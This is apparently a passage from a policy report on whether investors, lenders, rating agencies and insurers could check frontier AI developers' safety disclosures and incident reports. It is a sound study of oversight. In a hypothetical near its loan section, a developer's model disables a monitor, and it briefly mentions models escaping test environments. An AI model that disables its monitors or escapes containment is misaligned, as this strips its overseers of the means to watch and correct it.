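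Even that settlement would require proof that revealing the truth caused the share price to fall. Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to safety, and Anthropic's fell by about 18% between its first trade and November 27. If a company's share price typically moves by 2% a day after allowing for the wider market, an expert witness would need a drop of about 4% to be reasonably confident that it wasn't chance. For a $1 trillion company, that is $40 billion. A hidden incident that cost shareholders $10 billion might therefore lead to no damages.

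Other shareholders bear part of the cost of any settlement. A pension fund that bought half its shares before the false statement and half afterward would receive money for the second half and, as owner of the first half, help pay that money. Lawyers also take part of the settlement. Insurance may cover some of the cost, and the executives who approved the statement often pay nothing.

The biggest problem is that investors may prefer bad news to stay hidden. Much of the $10 billion fall comes from the incident, not from the lie, so shareholders would lose that part after an honest report too. Suppose an honest report would cost them $10 billion at once. If the company hides the incident and someone exposes it, they lose the same $10 billion, another $2 billion because customers and investors no longer trust the company, and $100 million for the settlement. In the earlier condition for deterrence,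 the gain from misreporting *G* is then $10 billion and the penalty *F* is $12.1 billion. Hiding the incident pays on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 83%.

A large market loss can therefore encourage concealment, because it raises the reward for hiding an incident almost as much as it raises the penalty for being caught. Only the extra $2.1 billion is a penalty for lying. Shareholders who plan to sell soon have the strongest reason to hope that no incident becomes public. Most of Anthropic's existing holders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the IPO, and its founders and larger holders must wait up to a year, so bad news just before those dates would be especially expensive for them.

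Some investors have better reasons to want the truth. Prospective buyers want to learn about an incident before they invest, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, have a reason to look for one. An index fund owns shares in thousands of companies that a dangerous model could harm, so it may gain more from honest reporting than it loses on its shares in the developer. If a hidden problem is likely to cause a visible accident, exposure may be close to certain, in which case even a selfish long-term shareholder is better off with an early report.

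## Lenders, bondholders and credit-rating agencies

A lender can ask for private information before it lends and until the loan is repaid. It also has less reason than a shareholder to gamble on a problem staying hidden. Good news can double a developer's share price, but a lender collects at most its money back with interest, so it focuses more on what could go wrong.

Companies borrow from banks or sell bonds, which are debts that investors can trade. Banks often lend through a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. The company pays a small fee on whatever it doesn't use.

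### How a loan could expose a missing report

Suppose a developer's model disabled a monitor in March, and the developer never filed the incident report it owed California. In June the developer borrows from a group of banks. A typical loan agreement would give the banks several chances to find out.

| Stage | What the banks receive | How the missing report could surface | What the banks can do |
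|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence, before signing | Answers to their questions and internal documents | The incident tracker lists an event that the state filings omit | Refuse to lend, charge more or insist that the developer file first |
| Representations, at signing and usually at each new borrowing | Statements that the developer obeys the law and has given accurate information | Later evidence contradicts a statement | Refuse new loans or declare a default |
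| Information covenants | Accounts, plus notice of major lawsuits, investigations and defaults | The attorney general opens an investigation | Ask for the records behind it |
| Officer's certificate, usually quarterly | An executive's signed statement that no default exists | The executive asks staff before signing | Treat a false certificate as a default |
| Inspection | Access to records and managers, often once a year | An inspector reads the security records | Demand an explanation |

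Due diligence is the best of these chances, because the developer wants the money and the banks can still refuse to lend. SB 53 keeps the public from reading incident reports, but it doesn't stop a developer from showing banks its own filings. Banks can also hire the technical expertise that their loan officers lack, as lenders to power plants routinely do when they appoint an independent engineer to check the design and construction. The borrower pays, but the lenders choose the engineer and receive the report, so the engineer has much less of a conflict of interest than an auditor picked by the company.

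After signing, the banks depend heavily on the borrower's representations. The usual representation about obeying the law normally exempts violations that wouldn't have a "material adverse effect" on the borrower's business or its ability to repay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of sales at that rate, so a missing incident report would probably not make this representation false.

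Borrowers usually also represent that the information they gave the lenders is accurate and doesn't mislead by omission. If the developer gave the banks its transparency report, a materially false claim in it could breach that clause, even if the fine were small. The banks can also draft their own representation without the exemption, for instance that the developer has filed every incident report it owes. They could define an incident more broadly than the state laws do, to include the theft of a model's weights even when nobody gets hurt.

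An executive, often the chief financial officer, has to sign the officer's certificate. She may well ask the safety team first, and a manager who has kept quiet about the March incident then has to tell her or lie to her. Lying to a bank can also bring much harsher penalties than lying in a safety framework. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to influence an insured bank's decision on a loan faces up to 30 years in prison. An executive who honestly didn't know about the incident commits no crime. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove the statement was material.

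Banks don't use their inspection rights much. *Bank monitoring* (Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl, 2021) found that lenders made site visits or commissioned outside appraisals for only about a fifth of the shared loans in its sample. An appraiser valuing a company's collateral is also unlikely to read its security alerts.

### Why bondholders see less

Bond buyers normally get an offering document and then whatever the company publishes. Many don't want anything more, because an investor with important private information can't legally trade on it. Some investors in bank loans decline private information for the same reason.

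SpaceX, which owns xAI, offered unsecured bonds to large institutional investors in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Launches Bond Offering To Repay Existing Loans* (2026). Section 11 doesn't cover such offerings or private sales of shares, so if SpaceX misled the bond buyers about xAI's safety record, they would generally have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

Bondholders also find it harder than banks to act together. A group of banks can usually decide by majority vote, and the banks know one another. Bondholders act through a trustee, and the owners of 25% of an issue must typically join together to demand early repayment. For a $5 billion issue, investors with $1.25 billion of bonds would have to find each other and agree. Most would sell instead, which can raise the company's borrowing costs but doesn't produce new evidence about what happened.

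### What the developers owe

Bank lending to frontier developers started small, with a $4 billion credit line for OpenAI in October 2024 and a $2.5 billion one for Anthropic in May 2025, according to Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree* (2025). In the table, Anthropic's current terms come from The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), OpenAI's figure from Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تتلقى تمويلاً استعداداً للطرح* (2026), and SpaceX's current terms from Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026).

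| Borrower | Debt | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $15 billion bank facility, September 2026 | Five years; interest of 0.75 to 1.25 points above a benchmark, depending on credit rating |
| Anthropic | $6.2 billion of notes held by Amazon at the end of June 2026 | Convertible into shares |
| Companies that buy chips and lease them to Anthropic | $35 billion and $63 billion | The chipmaker Broadcom supports most of the senior debt |
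| OpenAI | Bank facilities of more than $5 billion by July 2026 | None |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $25 billion of bonds, June 2026 | Interest of 5.35% to 6.65% |

No known covenant in any of this debt mentions safety frameworks, model reports or incident reports. The published terms concern price, collateral, guarantees and revenue. Anthropic's bank facility may well contain the usual promise to obey the law, with the usual exemption. Listed companies generally must file their important credit agreements with the SEC, so outsiders can often check the wording of such promises, but not the certificates and answers that banks receive under those agreements.

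The banks also have little influence over Anthropic at present. It had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including unused bank facilities, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Cash and short-term investments made up $131.8 billion of that. The remaining $14.8 billion suggests that Anthropic had used almost none of its $15 billion facility. If so, the banks have almost no loans to call in, and a threat to withhold new ones wouldn't worry a company with that much cash.

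Lenders' access may shrink further as Anthropic's credit improves. They lose the facility's guarantees and collateral if two of the three main credit-rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, meaning a moderate or low risk of default. Lenders also tend to ask strong borrowers for fewer covenants and inspections, which makes sense when their concern is repayment. But a company that is very likely to repay its debts can still file false safety reports.

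### Guarantees in place of checks

Lenders who can't assess a borrower often ask someone else to take the risk. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. After the first attempt stalled, it offered the banks a corporate guarantee, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. A guarantee protects the banks even if they learn nothing more about OpenAI. SoftBank reportedly also had to cut a loan of this kind to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

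Much of the lending for data centers and chips works the same way. Nvidia was reportedly considering guaranteeing a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI data center campus (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026). In the $63 billion deal, a new company buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little, Broadcom covers much of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion.

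The senior lenders in that deal therefore need to watch Broadcom more closely than Anthropic. Broadcom has a reason to investigate Anthropic, but it gave the guarantee to sell chips, and a seller who asks awkward questions about safety may lose the sale. An analyst quoted by UA.News thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia.

The junior lenders have no such protection and depend on Anthropic's lease payments. Funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone provided $9 billion of the $18 billion of junior debt, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. An investor of that size can negotiate for private information much as a bank does. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* reports that in the earlier $35 billion deal, the junior debt paid 8.5% and the senior debt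 5.75%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points roughly measures what investors charged for being repaid later and for relying on Anthropic instead of Broadcom.

### Compute suppliers as creditors

Anthropic owes far more under its computing contracts than it has borrowed. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that a leaked draft had put the commitments at $518 billion, and that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of that sum whether or not it used the capacity.

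A supplier with such a contract is in much the same position as a lender, because it spends money on data centers now, collects payments over years and loses money if the developer fails. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Oracle is similarly exposed to OpenAI, which accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts.

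Suppliers also know things that banks don't, such as how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which could help establish whether the state laws cover the developer. They also hold the network records that an auditor would want to compare with the developer's own logs. But cloud companies generally promise not to examine what customers run on their servers, and the total chip-hours rented doesn't show how many went into training a particular model.

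A supplier could threaten to cut off a developer's computing power, which would hurt the developer much more than losing a credit line. But suppliers have little reason to do this over a missing report. Cutting off Anthropic would cost SpaceX $3.1 billion in sales a month. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose both sales and some of the value of their shares.

The published triggers in these creditors' agreements are tied to revenue and the delivery of computing capacity. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would cost it an extra $1.68 billion a year on the full amount. Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

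Triggers like these can make honest reporting more expensive. If a developer reports an alarming test result and delays a model, its revenue falls while its computing bills continue. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), Anthropic must pay nearly $70 billion over the next 12 months, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic has enough cash to absorb a delay of some weeks. For a developer with less cash, a missed revenue target could raise interest costs just as sales fell, giving it more reason to hide the result.

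### Tying interest to verified results

Sustainability-linked loans offer a way to make safety reporting matter to lenders. The borrower agrees to targets, such as lower carbon emissions, and the interest rate falls slightly if the borrower meets them or rises if it doesn't. The Dutch company Philips signed one of the first in 2017, a €1 billion facility tied to its score from an outside sustainability rater. The brewer AB InBev signed one for $10.1 billion in 2021, with targets including water efficiency and greenhouse gas emissions. The lending industry's voluntary principles now call for an outside verifier to check the results at least once a year.

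The interest steps are small, commonly between 0.025 and 0.1 percentage points. Suppose an AI developer has borrowed all of a $10 billion facility, and its rate rises by 0.05 points in any year when an outside verifier can't confirm that it filed every incident report it owed. The increase would cost

$10 billion × 0.0005 = $5 million a year

This is five times California's maximum fine for one violation. If the verifier has a 20% chance of catching a missing report, the step deters omissions that gain the developer less than $1 million. But a developer large enough to borrow $10 billion probably gains much more. For example, if it has $20 billion in annual revenue and a tenth of that comes from a new model, avoiding a week's delay in releasing the model would save about $38 million in sales. The step would cost the developer $500,000 a year if it had borrowed only $1 billion of the facility.

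The choice of target matters as much as the size of the interest-rate change. A loan that rewarded a developer for having no incidents would give it a reason to hide them. The verifier should instead start from raw security records, as a good auditor would, and check whether the developer reported the incidents it had. In most sustainability-linked loans the borrower hires the verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as in an ordinary audit.

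A bank that lent a tenth of the $10 billion would earn an extra $500,000 a year from a missed target, so unlike an auditor, it would gain directly from bad news. But it may have much larger fees at stake. In the earlier example, an underwriter earned about $81 million from Anthropic's IPO, 162 times that extra annual interest. Morgan Stanley led both Anthropic's bank facility and its IPO. When Bank of America made its first loan to OpenAI, a $520 million credit line, it also hoped to advise on the company's IPO, according to The Spokesman-Review's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026).

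Research on existing loans is not very encouraging. In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh (2022) studied a global market that grew from $6 billion in 2016 to $322 billion in 2021. The borrowers were mostly large companies that already scored well on environmental and social measures. Those whose loans disclosed little about their terms tended to see their scores fall afterward. In 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned of weak incentives, unambitious targets and possible conflicts of interest in this market.

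Larger interest-rate increases can work as designed. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target, and the interest rate on about €10 billion of its sustainability-linked bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, or roughly €25 million a year. Investors could verify the miss because Enel publishes its emissions per unit of electricity, calculated by an agreed method. AI safety has few measures like that. Whether a developer filed a report on time could be one, but whether an episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" could not.

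### What lenders do after a breach

When a borrower breaches a loan agreement, lenders can waive the breach, renegotiate the terms, stop lending, or accelerate the loan, which means demanding full repayment at once. They rarely accelerate, because doing so may bankrupt a struggling company, and the lenders could then lose more than if they had waited.

Breaches are nevertheless common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, searched the SEC filings of US nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaching a financial covenant, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. After a breach, companies cut investment, acquisitions and debt, and more of them replaced their chief executives. Lenders evidently use a breach to gain influence over a company even when they don't demand repayment.

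In a sample of 128 companies that breached loan terms in the 1980s, Chen and Wei (1993) found that lenders waived fewer than half of the breaches. But changes to loan terms are routine for healthy companies too. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, examined 1,000 loan agreements and found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated over 90% of the longer-term ones before they fell due.

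Renegotiating a loan could help lenders verify safety disclosures. Banks that learned of a hidden incident could offer a waiver if the developer let an investigator of their choice search its records. But the studies cover financial covenants, which lenders can check against audited accounts every quarter. Nobody audits whether a company's statements about AI incidents are true, so lenders would find it much harder to notice a breach of a safety covenant.

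Lenders also have fewer covenants to enforce than they once did. In *Losing Control?*, Griffin, Nini and Smith found that the share of US listed companies reporting a breach fell by almost 70% between 1997 and 2016, and they link the decline to looser covenants. When banks are competing to lend to a developer, the developer can probably refuse an unusual covenant on incident reporting.

### What credit-rating agencies examine

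Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay by looking at its earnings, debts, competitors and management. The borrower usually pays for the rating. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, BBB- and above is investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". Many pension funds and insurers can't buy junk bonds, so a one-step difference at that boundary can matter a great deal. The US market for investment-grade corporate bonds is about $8.6 trillion, and the junk-bond market is about $1.7 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

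SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies: Baa1 from Moody's (equivalent to BBB+), BBB+ from Fitch and BBB from S&P, as CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies* reports. A smaller agency, KBRA, gave Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade. The three main agencies had not published ratings for Anthropic by late November, and no rating of OpenAI is public.

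Press accounts of these ratings barely mention safety incidents. The agencies' main concerns about SpaceX were Elon Musk's control, the development of its Starship rocket, new satellites and the scale of its AI investment, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Dips On Profit-Taking Despite Investment-Grade Ratings*. Bond investors worry about Anthropic's profitability, its spending commitments and its lack of other businesses. Yet the first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways.

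Fitch stress-tested AI's effects on about 3,500 borrowers. All 23 that operate data centers for AI training scored 60 or more out of 100 for risk, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Disruption Puts One In 10 Companies At Risk*. Fitch cited their rapid expansion, dependence on a few customers and buildings that are hard to use for anything else. Another agency, Morningstar DBRS, treats weak AI governance as a credit problem for insurers, according to Mills (2026), *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings*.

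A credit-rating agency would probably react to a safety failure once it became expensive. Hackers stole the data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax from stable to negative, citing the cost of the breach. The breach had been public for 20 months by then, so the change didn't help anyone discover it.

Agencies generally don't audit what a company gives them. KBRA worked from Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and internal forecasts, according to CoinGape. It didn't have enough data for a full financial model, so it used a scoring system, and Anthropic hadn't given it details of the $42 billion in notes that the company might issue. An agency with such limited financial information is unlikely to find a missing incident report. The three main agencies have relied on misleading information, and still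 rated the energy company Enron investment grade four days before it went bankrupt in 2001.

The borrower pays the agency, which can also distort the rating. Before 2008 the agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims that it had misled investors about its ratings, and Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017.

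Bad forecasts could explain some of those downgrades, but an earlier change in who paid for ratings offers cleaner evidence of how payment affects them. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower until it began charging issuers in 1974, when they rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from giving higher ratings.

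AI developers are valuable clients for the same reason. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* relays a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs lobbied the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings after they went public. Moody's also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic that lets people use its ratings and data inside Claude, according to its *Anthropic partnership* page. None of this shows that a rating is wrong, and S&P has cut the rating of a client in the same industry, Oracle, to BBB- and called OpenAI a "key credit risk". Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, thought even the BBB- rating was too generous.

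### Harm that lenders don't bear

A lender cares about an AI incident only as far as it threatens repayment. Banks estimate this with a standard formula:

expected loss = amount lent × chance of default × share lost in a default

Suppose a developer has borrowed $10 billion from banks and hides a test result implying a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. If the banks would lose 60% of their money, their expected loss is $6 million a year, which an extra 0.06 percentage points of interest would cover. If the catastrophe would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $1 billion a year. The banks' share of the combined expected loss is about 0.6%.

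Collateral makes the banks' expected loss even smaller. In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral can usually collect from it before people suing over injuries receive anything. If collateral cut the banks' loss from 60% to 10%, they would expect to lose only $1 million a year. A guarantee from another company could reduce that further.

Lenders are more useful for detecting problems that would drive away customers or lead a regulator to halt a product, since these directly threaten revenue. They may also favor caution more than shareholders do. If a developer can release a risky model that will either triple its profits or ruin it, shareholders might accept the gamble, but lenders would lose money in a failure without sharing in the extra profits from a success. But a bank whose loan falls due next year has little reason to care about a danger that may take five years to appear. Blackstone's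 funds rely on lease payments from Anthropic that Broadcom does not guarantee, so they have a stronger reason than most lenders to ask what Anthropic's models have done.

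## Insurers

A liability insurer agrees to pay the damages that a developer owes to people its models harm, so it has to consider harm that lenders can mostly ignore. It first decides whether to insure the developer, on what terms and at what price. During this process, called underwriting, the insurer can compare the developer's safety disclosures with the developer's internal records.

### What insurers check, and when

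An underwriter could ask a developer to list every time a model escaped its test environment and to state whether it has filed all required incident reports.

| Tool | When insurers use it | How it could expose or punish misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Application questions | Before cover starts and at renewal | The developer's list of incidents doesn't match its public reports |
| Technical inspection | Before cover starts or during the policy | Testers get worse results than the transparency report gives |
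| Premium changes | Usually at renewal | The developer pays more for what the insurer has found |
| Incident notice | During the policy, once a claim has arrived or seems likely | The developer describes an event that it never reported to the state |
| Warranties (promises that a safeguard is in place) | At any time, but mostly after a claim | Investigators find that the safeguard was missing |
| Exclusions | Written in advance, applied after a claim | The insurer investigates what caused the loss |
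| Rescission (canceling a policy from the start because of a misstatement) | Mostly after a claim | The insurer compares the application with what investigators found |

Insurers can discover a problem before anyone is hurt by questioning developers and inspecting their work. But they often investigate most closely after a claim, when finding that the developer gave a false answer could let them refuse to pay.

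Travelers sold a cyber policy in April 2022 to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer. ICS's chief executive had signed an application stating that the company used multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Hackers hit ICS with ransomware in May. Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, alleging that the answer was false, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). ICS agreed in August to let the court rescind it, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. If Travelers was right, its underwriters had accepted a false answer that they could have tested in April.

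An omission can go unchallenged for much longer. An Illinois court let the insurer Berkley rescind a policy because the policyholder, Call One, hadn't disclosed a City of Chicago audit when renewing it, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025). Berkley hadn't known about Call One's liabilities when it renewed the policy, and it asked for rescission four years after the application.

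Insurers can also require clients to keep using the safeguards they list in their applications. After a data breach at Cottage Health, a hospital operator, its insurer Columbia relied on an exclusion for clients that stop doing so, according to Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements*. An insurer of AI developers could apply the same exclusion to a developer that stops the monitoring described in its safety framework.

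Cost largely explains when insurers audit. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models an insurer that sets premiums from clients' own descriptions of their security and audits clients only after they make a claim. This is cheaper than auditing every client, but the insurer never audits incidents that don't lead to claims. A critical safety incident in the deception category need not cause harm, so an insurer that waits for claims would miss many such incidents.

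### The case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in AI Frontiers that the largest developers should have to buy liability insurance. An auditor's main financial interest is in keeping its client. An insurer also wants to keep its client, and it might hire the same specialists an auditor would, but it has to pay the claims if they underestimate the risk.

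Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster demand honest testing, since they are the ones it might burn. But an AI model can attack a company that never bought it, so the model's buyers may have less reason to demand honest testing.

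The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge any AI model itself. Insurers would write one-year policies but reassess the risk whenever a developer started a new frontier training run or decided to release a model's weights. An annual audit can miss such changes for months. Insurers would also charge more for systems they found hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to open their records.

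Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. This matters for verification because insurers normally keep what they learn about clients private. Without such a rule, an insurer could discover a missing incident report and raise the premium without telling anyone.

### How much an insurer has at stake

Every liability policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. If the harm is larger than the limit, the insurer's average annual cost is

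chance of the harm × policy limit

Suppose a developer has hidden a fault that creates a 1% annual chance of $20 billion in harm. An inspection would cost the insurer $2 million and lead to repairs that cut the chance to 0.5%. In an average year, those repairs would prevent $100 million of harm and save the insurer 0.5% of its policy limit.

| Policy limit | Insurer's average saving | Result after paying for the inspection |
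|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 | Loses $1.75 million |
| $400 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | $5 million | Gains $3 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | Gains $98 million |

With a $50 million limit, the insurer would lose money on an inspection, even though the total benefit to everyone would be fifty times the inspection's cost. Refusing the client or excluding the risk would be cheaper. The limit is realistic, since $50 million is the most that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers on its policy for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in property damage, twenty times that limit.

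A low limit also weakens the threat of rescission, because losing a $50 million policy would cost Anthropic less than 0.04% of its cash and short-term investments.

A law could require higher coverage limits, but only up to what insurers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of such cover, even by combining several policies, and puts the capital behind all US property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. By comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, whatever limit it has promised. Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants public oversight for those. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their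 money if a specified disaster happens.

Weil's best answer is that the same precautions often prevent small losses and enormous ones. Better containment would have helped stop the attack on Hugging Face and might also stop a far worse one. An insurer worried about a $50 million claim could therefore make a catastrophe less likely without pricing that risk. But this argument doesn't cover every disclosure. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may have little bearing on any claim an insurer expects to pay.

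The developer's liability also limits what the insurer can lose, because a liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes. Victims may have to prove both carelessness and causation. If they had a 20% chance of winning in the example, the insurer would break even on the inspection only with a policy limit of $2 billion. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore told California's advisers that insurance without liability would probably not work.

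Weil also argues that compulsory insurance would provide money for judgments a developer couldn't pay. This is more convincing for small developers than for the largest. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, but the company could now pay it from cash. If the purpose is to compensate victims, lawmakers may not want insurers to avoid paying because a developer lied on its application. For this reason, many states limit when insurers can rescind compulsory car insurance after an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect victims but remove much of the penalty for lying.

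### Setting a price with little data

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge AI risk well in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurers long lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and they set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

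Schwarcz and Wolff welcome SB 53 partly because incident reports could supply the missing data. But those reports are confidential, so an underwriter would still have to ask each developer for its own filings.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that insurers have priced new dangers before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure was roughly right. Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI model cheaply, which nobody can do to a reactor. This is an advantage only if the developer lets testers use the internal models that outsiders can't reach. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would gain from a larger insurance market.

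### When insurers prefer silence

An insurer pays for claims, so a false disclosure or a missing incident report costs it nothing unless someone sues, and filing the report might help a victim sue. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers cyber insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. Trout accepts that this happens and that it prevents companies from learning from attacks. He recommends disclosure laws. For catastrophes, he also recommends liability without proof of negligence, because lawyers would then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

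Insurance for directors creates a similar problem. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover directors because of a safety problem reported internally under the White House Accord, according to Hindustan Times. Directors would then have a stronger reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

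### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers that cover AI losses have never assessed that risk. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Many insurers are now excluding AI risk instead of asking customers about it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

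AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step". An insurer that excludes AI claims no longer has a financial reason to ask whether an AI company's reports are true.

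By contrast, leading cyber insurers now expressly cover some AI losses, but the limits are low. A $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once, which a frontier model could cause.

Specialist insurers examine AI systems more closely. They commonly run simulations to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times calls a "de facto audit". AIUC also publishes AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that covers areas such as security, safety, reliability and data protection, and requires an outside audit and technical tests. A company that sells a customer-service agent can use the certificate to reassure buyers. However, the standard applies to the product, so a certificate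 is not evidence that a frontier developer has followed its safety framework or reported every incident.

Insurers also sell specialist policies to the largest developers, partly to reassure regulators and investors. A low price would reassure them more than the existence of a policy. An insurer that charged $5 million a year for $50 million of cover might think the annual chance of a full payout was as high as 10%, while one that charged $500,000 for the same cover would have to think it was below 1%.

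Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover their possible liabilities. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." His firm would benefit from the demand he describes, but Anthropic had no such reason to exaggerate.

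Trout expects large developers to insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive puts the developer's own money at risk, so it adds no independent checker, and Trout would bar developers from using one to satisfy an insurance requirement. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Members would pay for each other's failures, so they would want to inspect each other. But the mutual's inspectors would see competitors' secrets, and all the members might prefer to keep an embarrassing incident within the group.

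### Did cyber insurers improve their clients' security?

Cyber insurers have tried to judge their clients' computer security for more than two decades. The evidence that this made clients safer is weak.

The most encouraging figure is that 76% of companies said they had increased security spending in order to apply for cover, in a 2024 survey cited by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body. This figure is self-reported, and higher spending doesn't necessarily prevent attacks. The association also acknowledges that insurers still struggle to tell safer clients from riskier ones.

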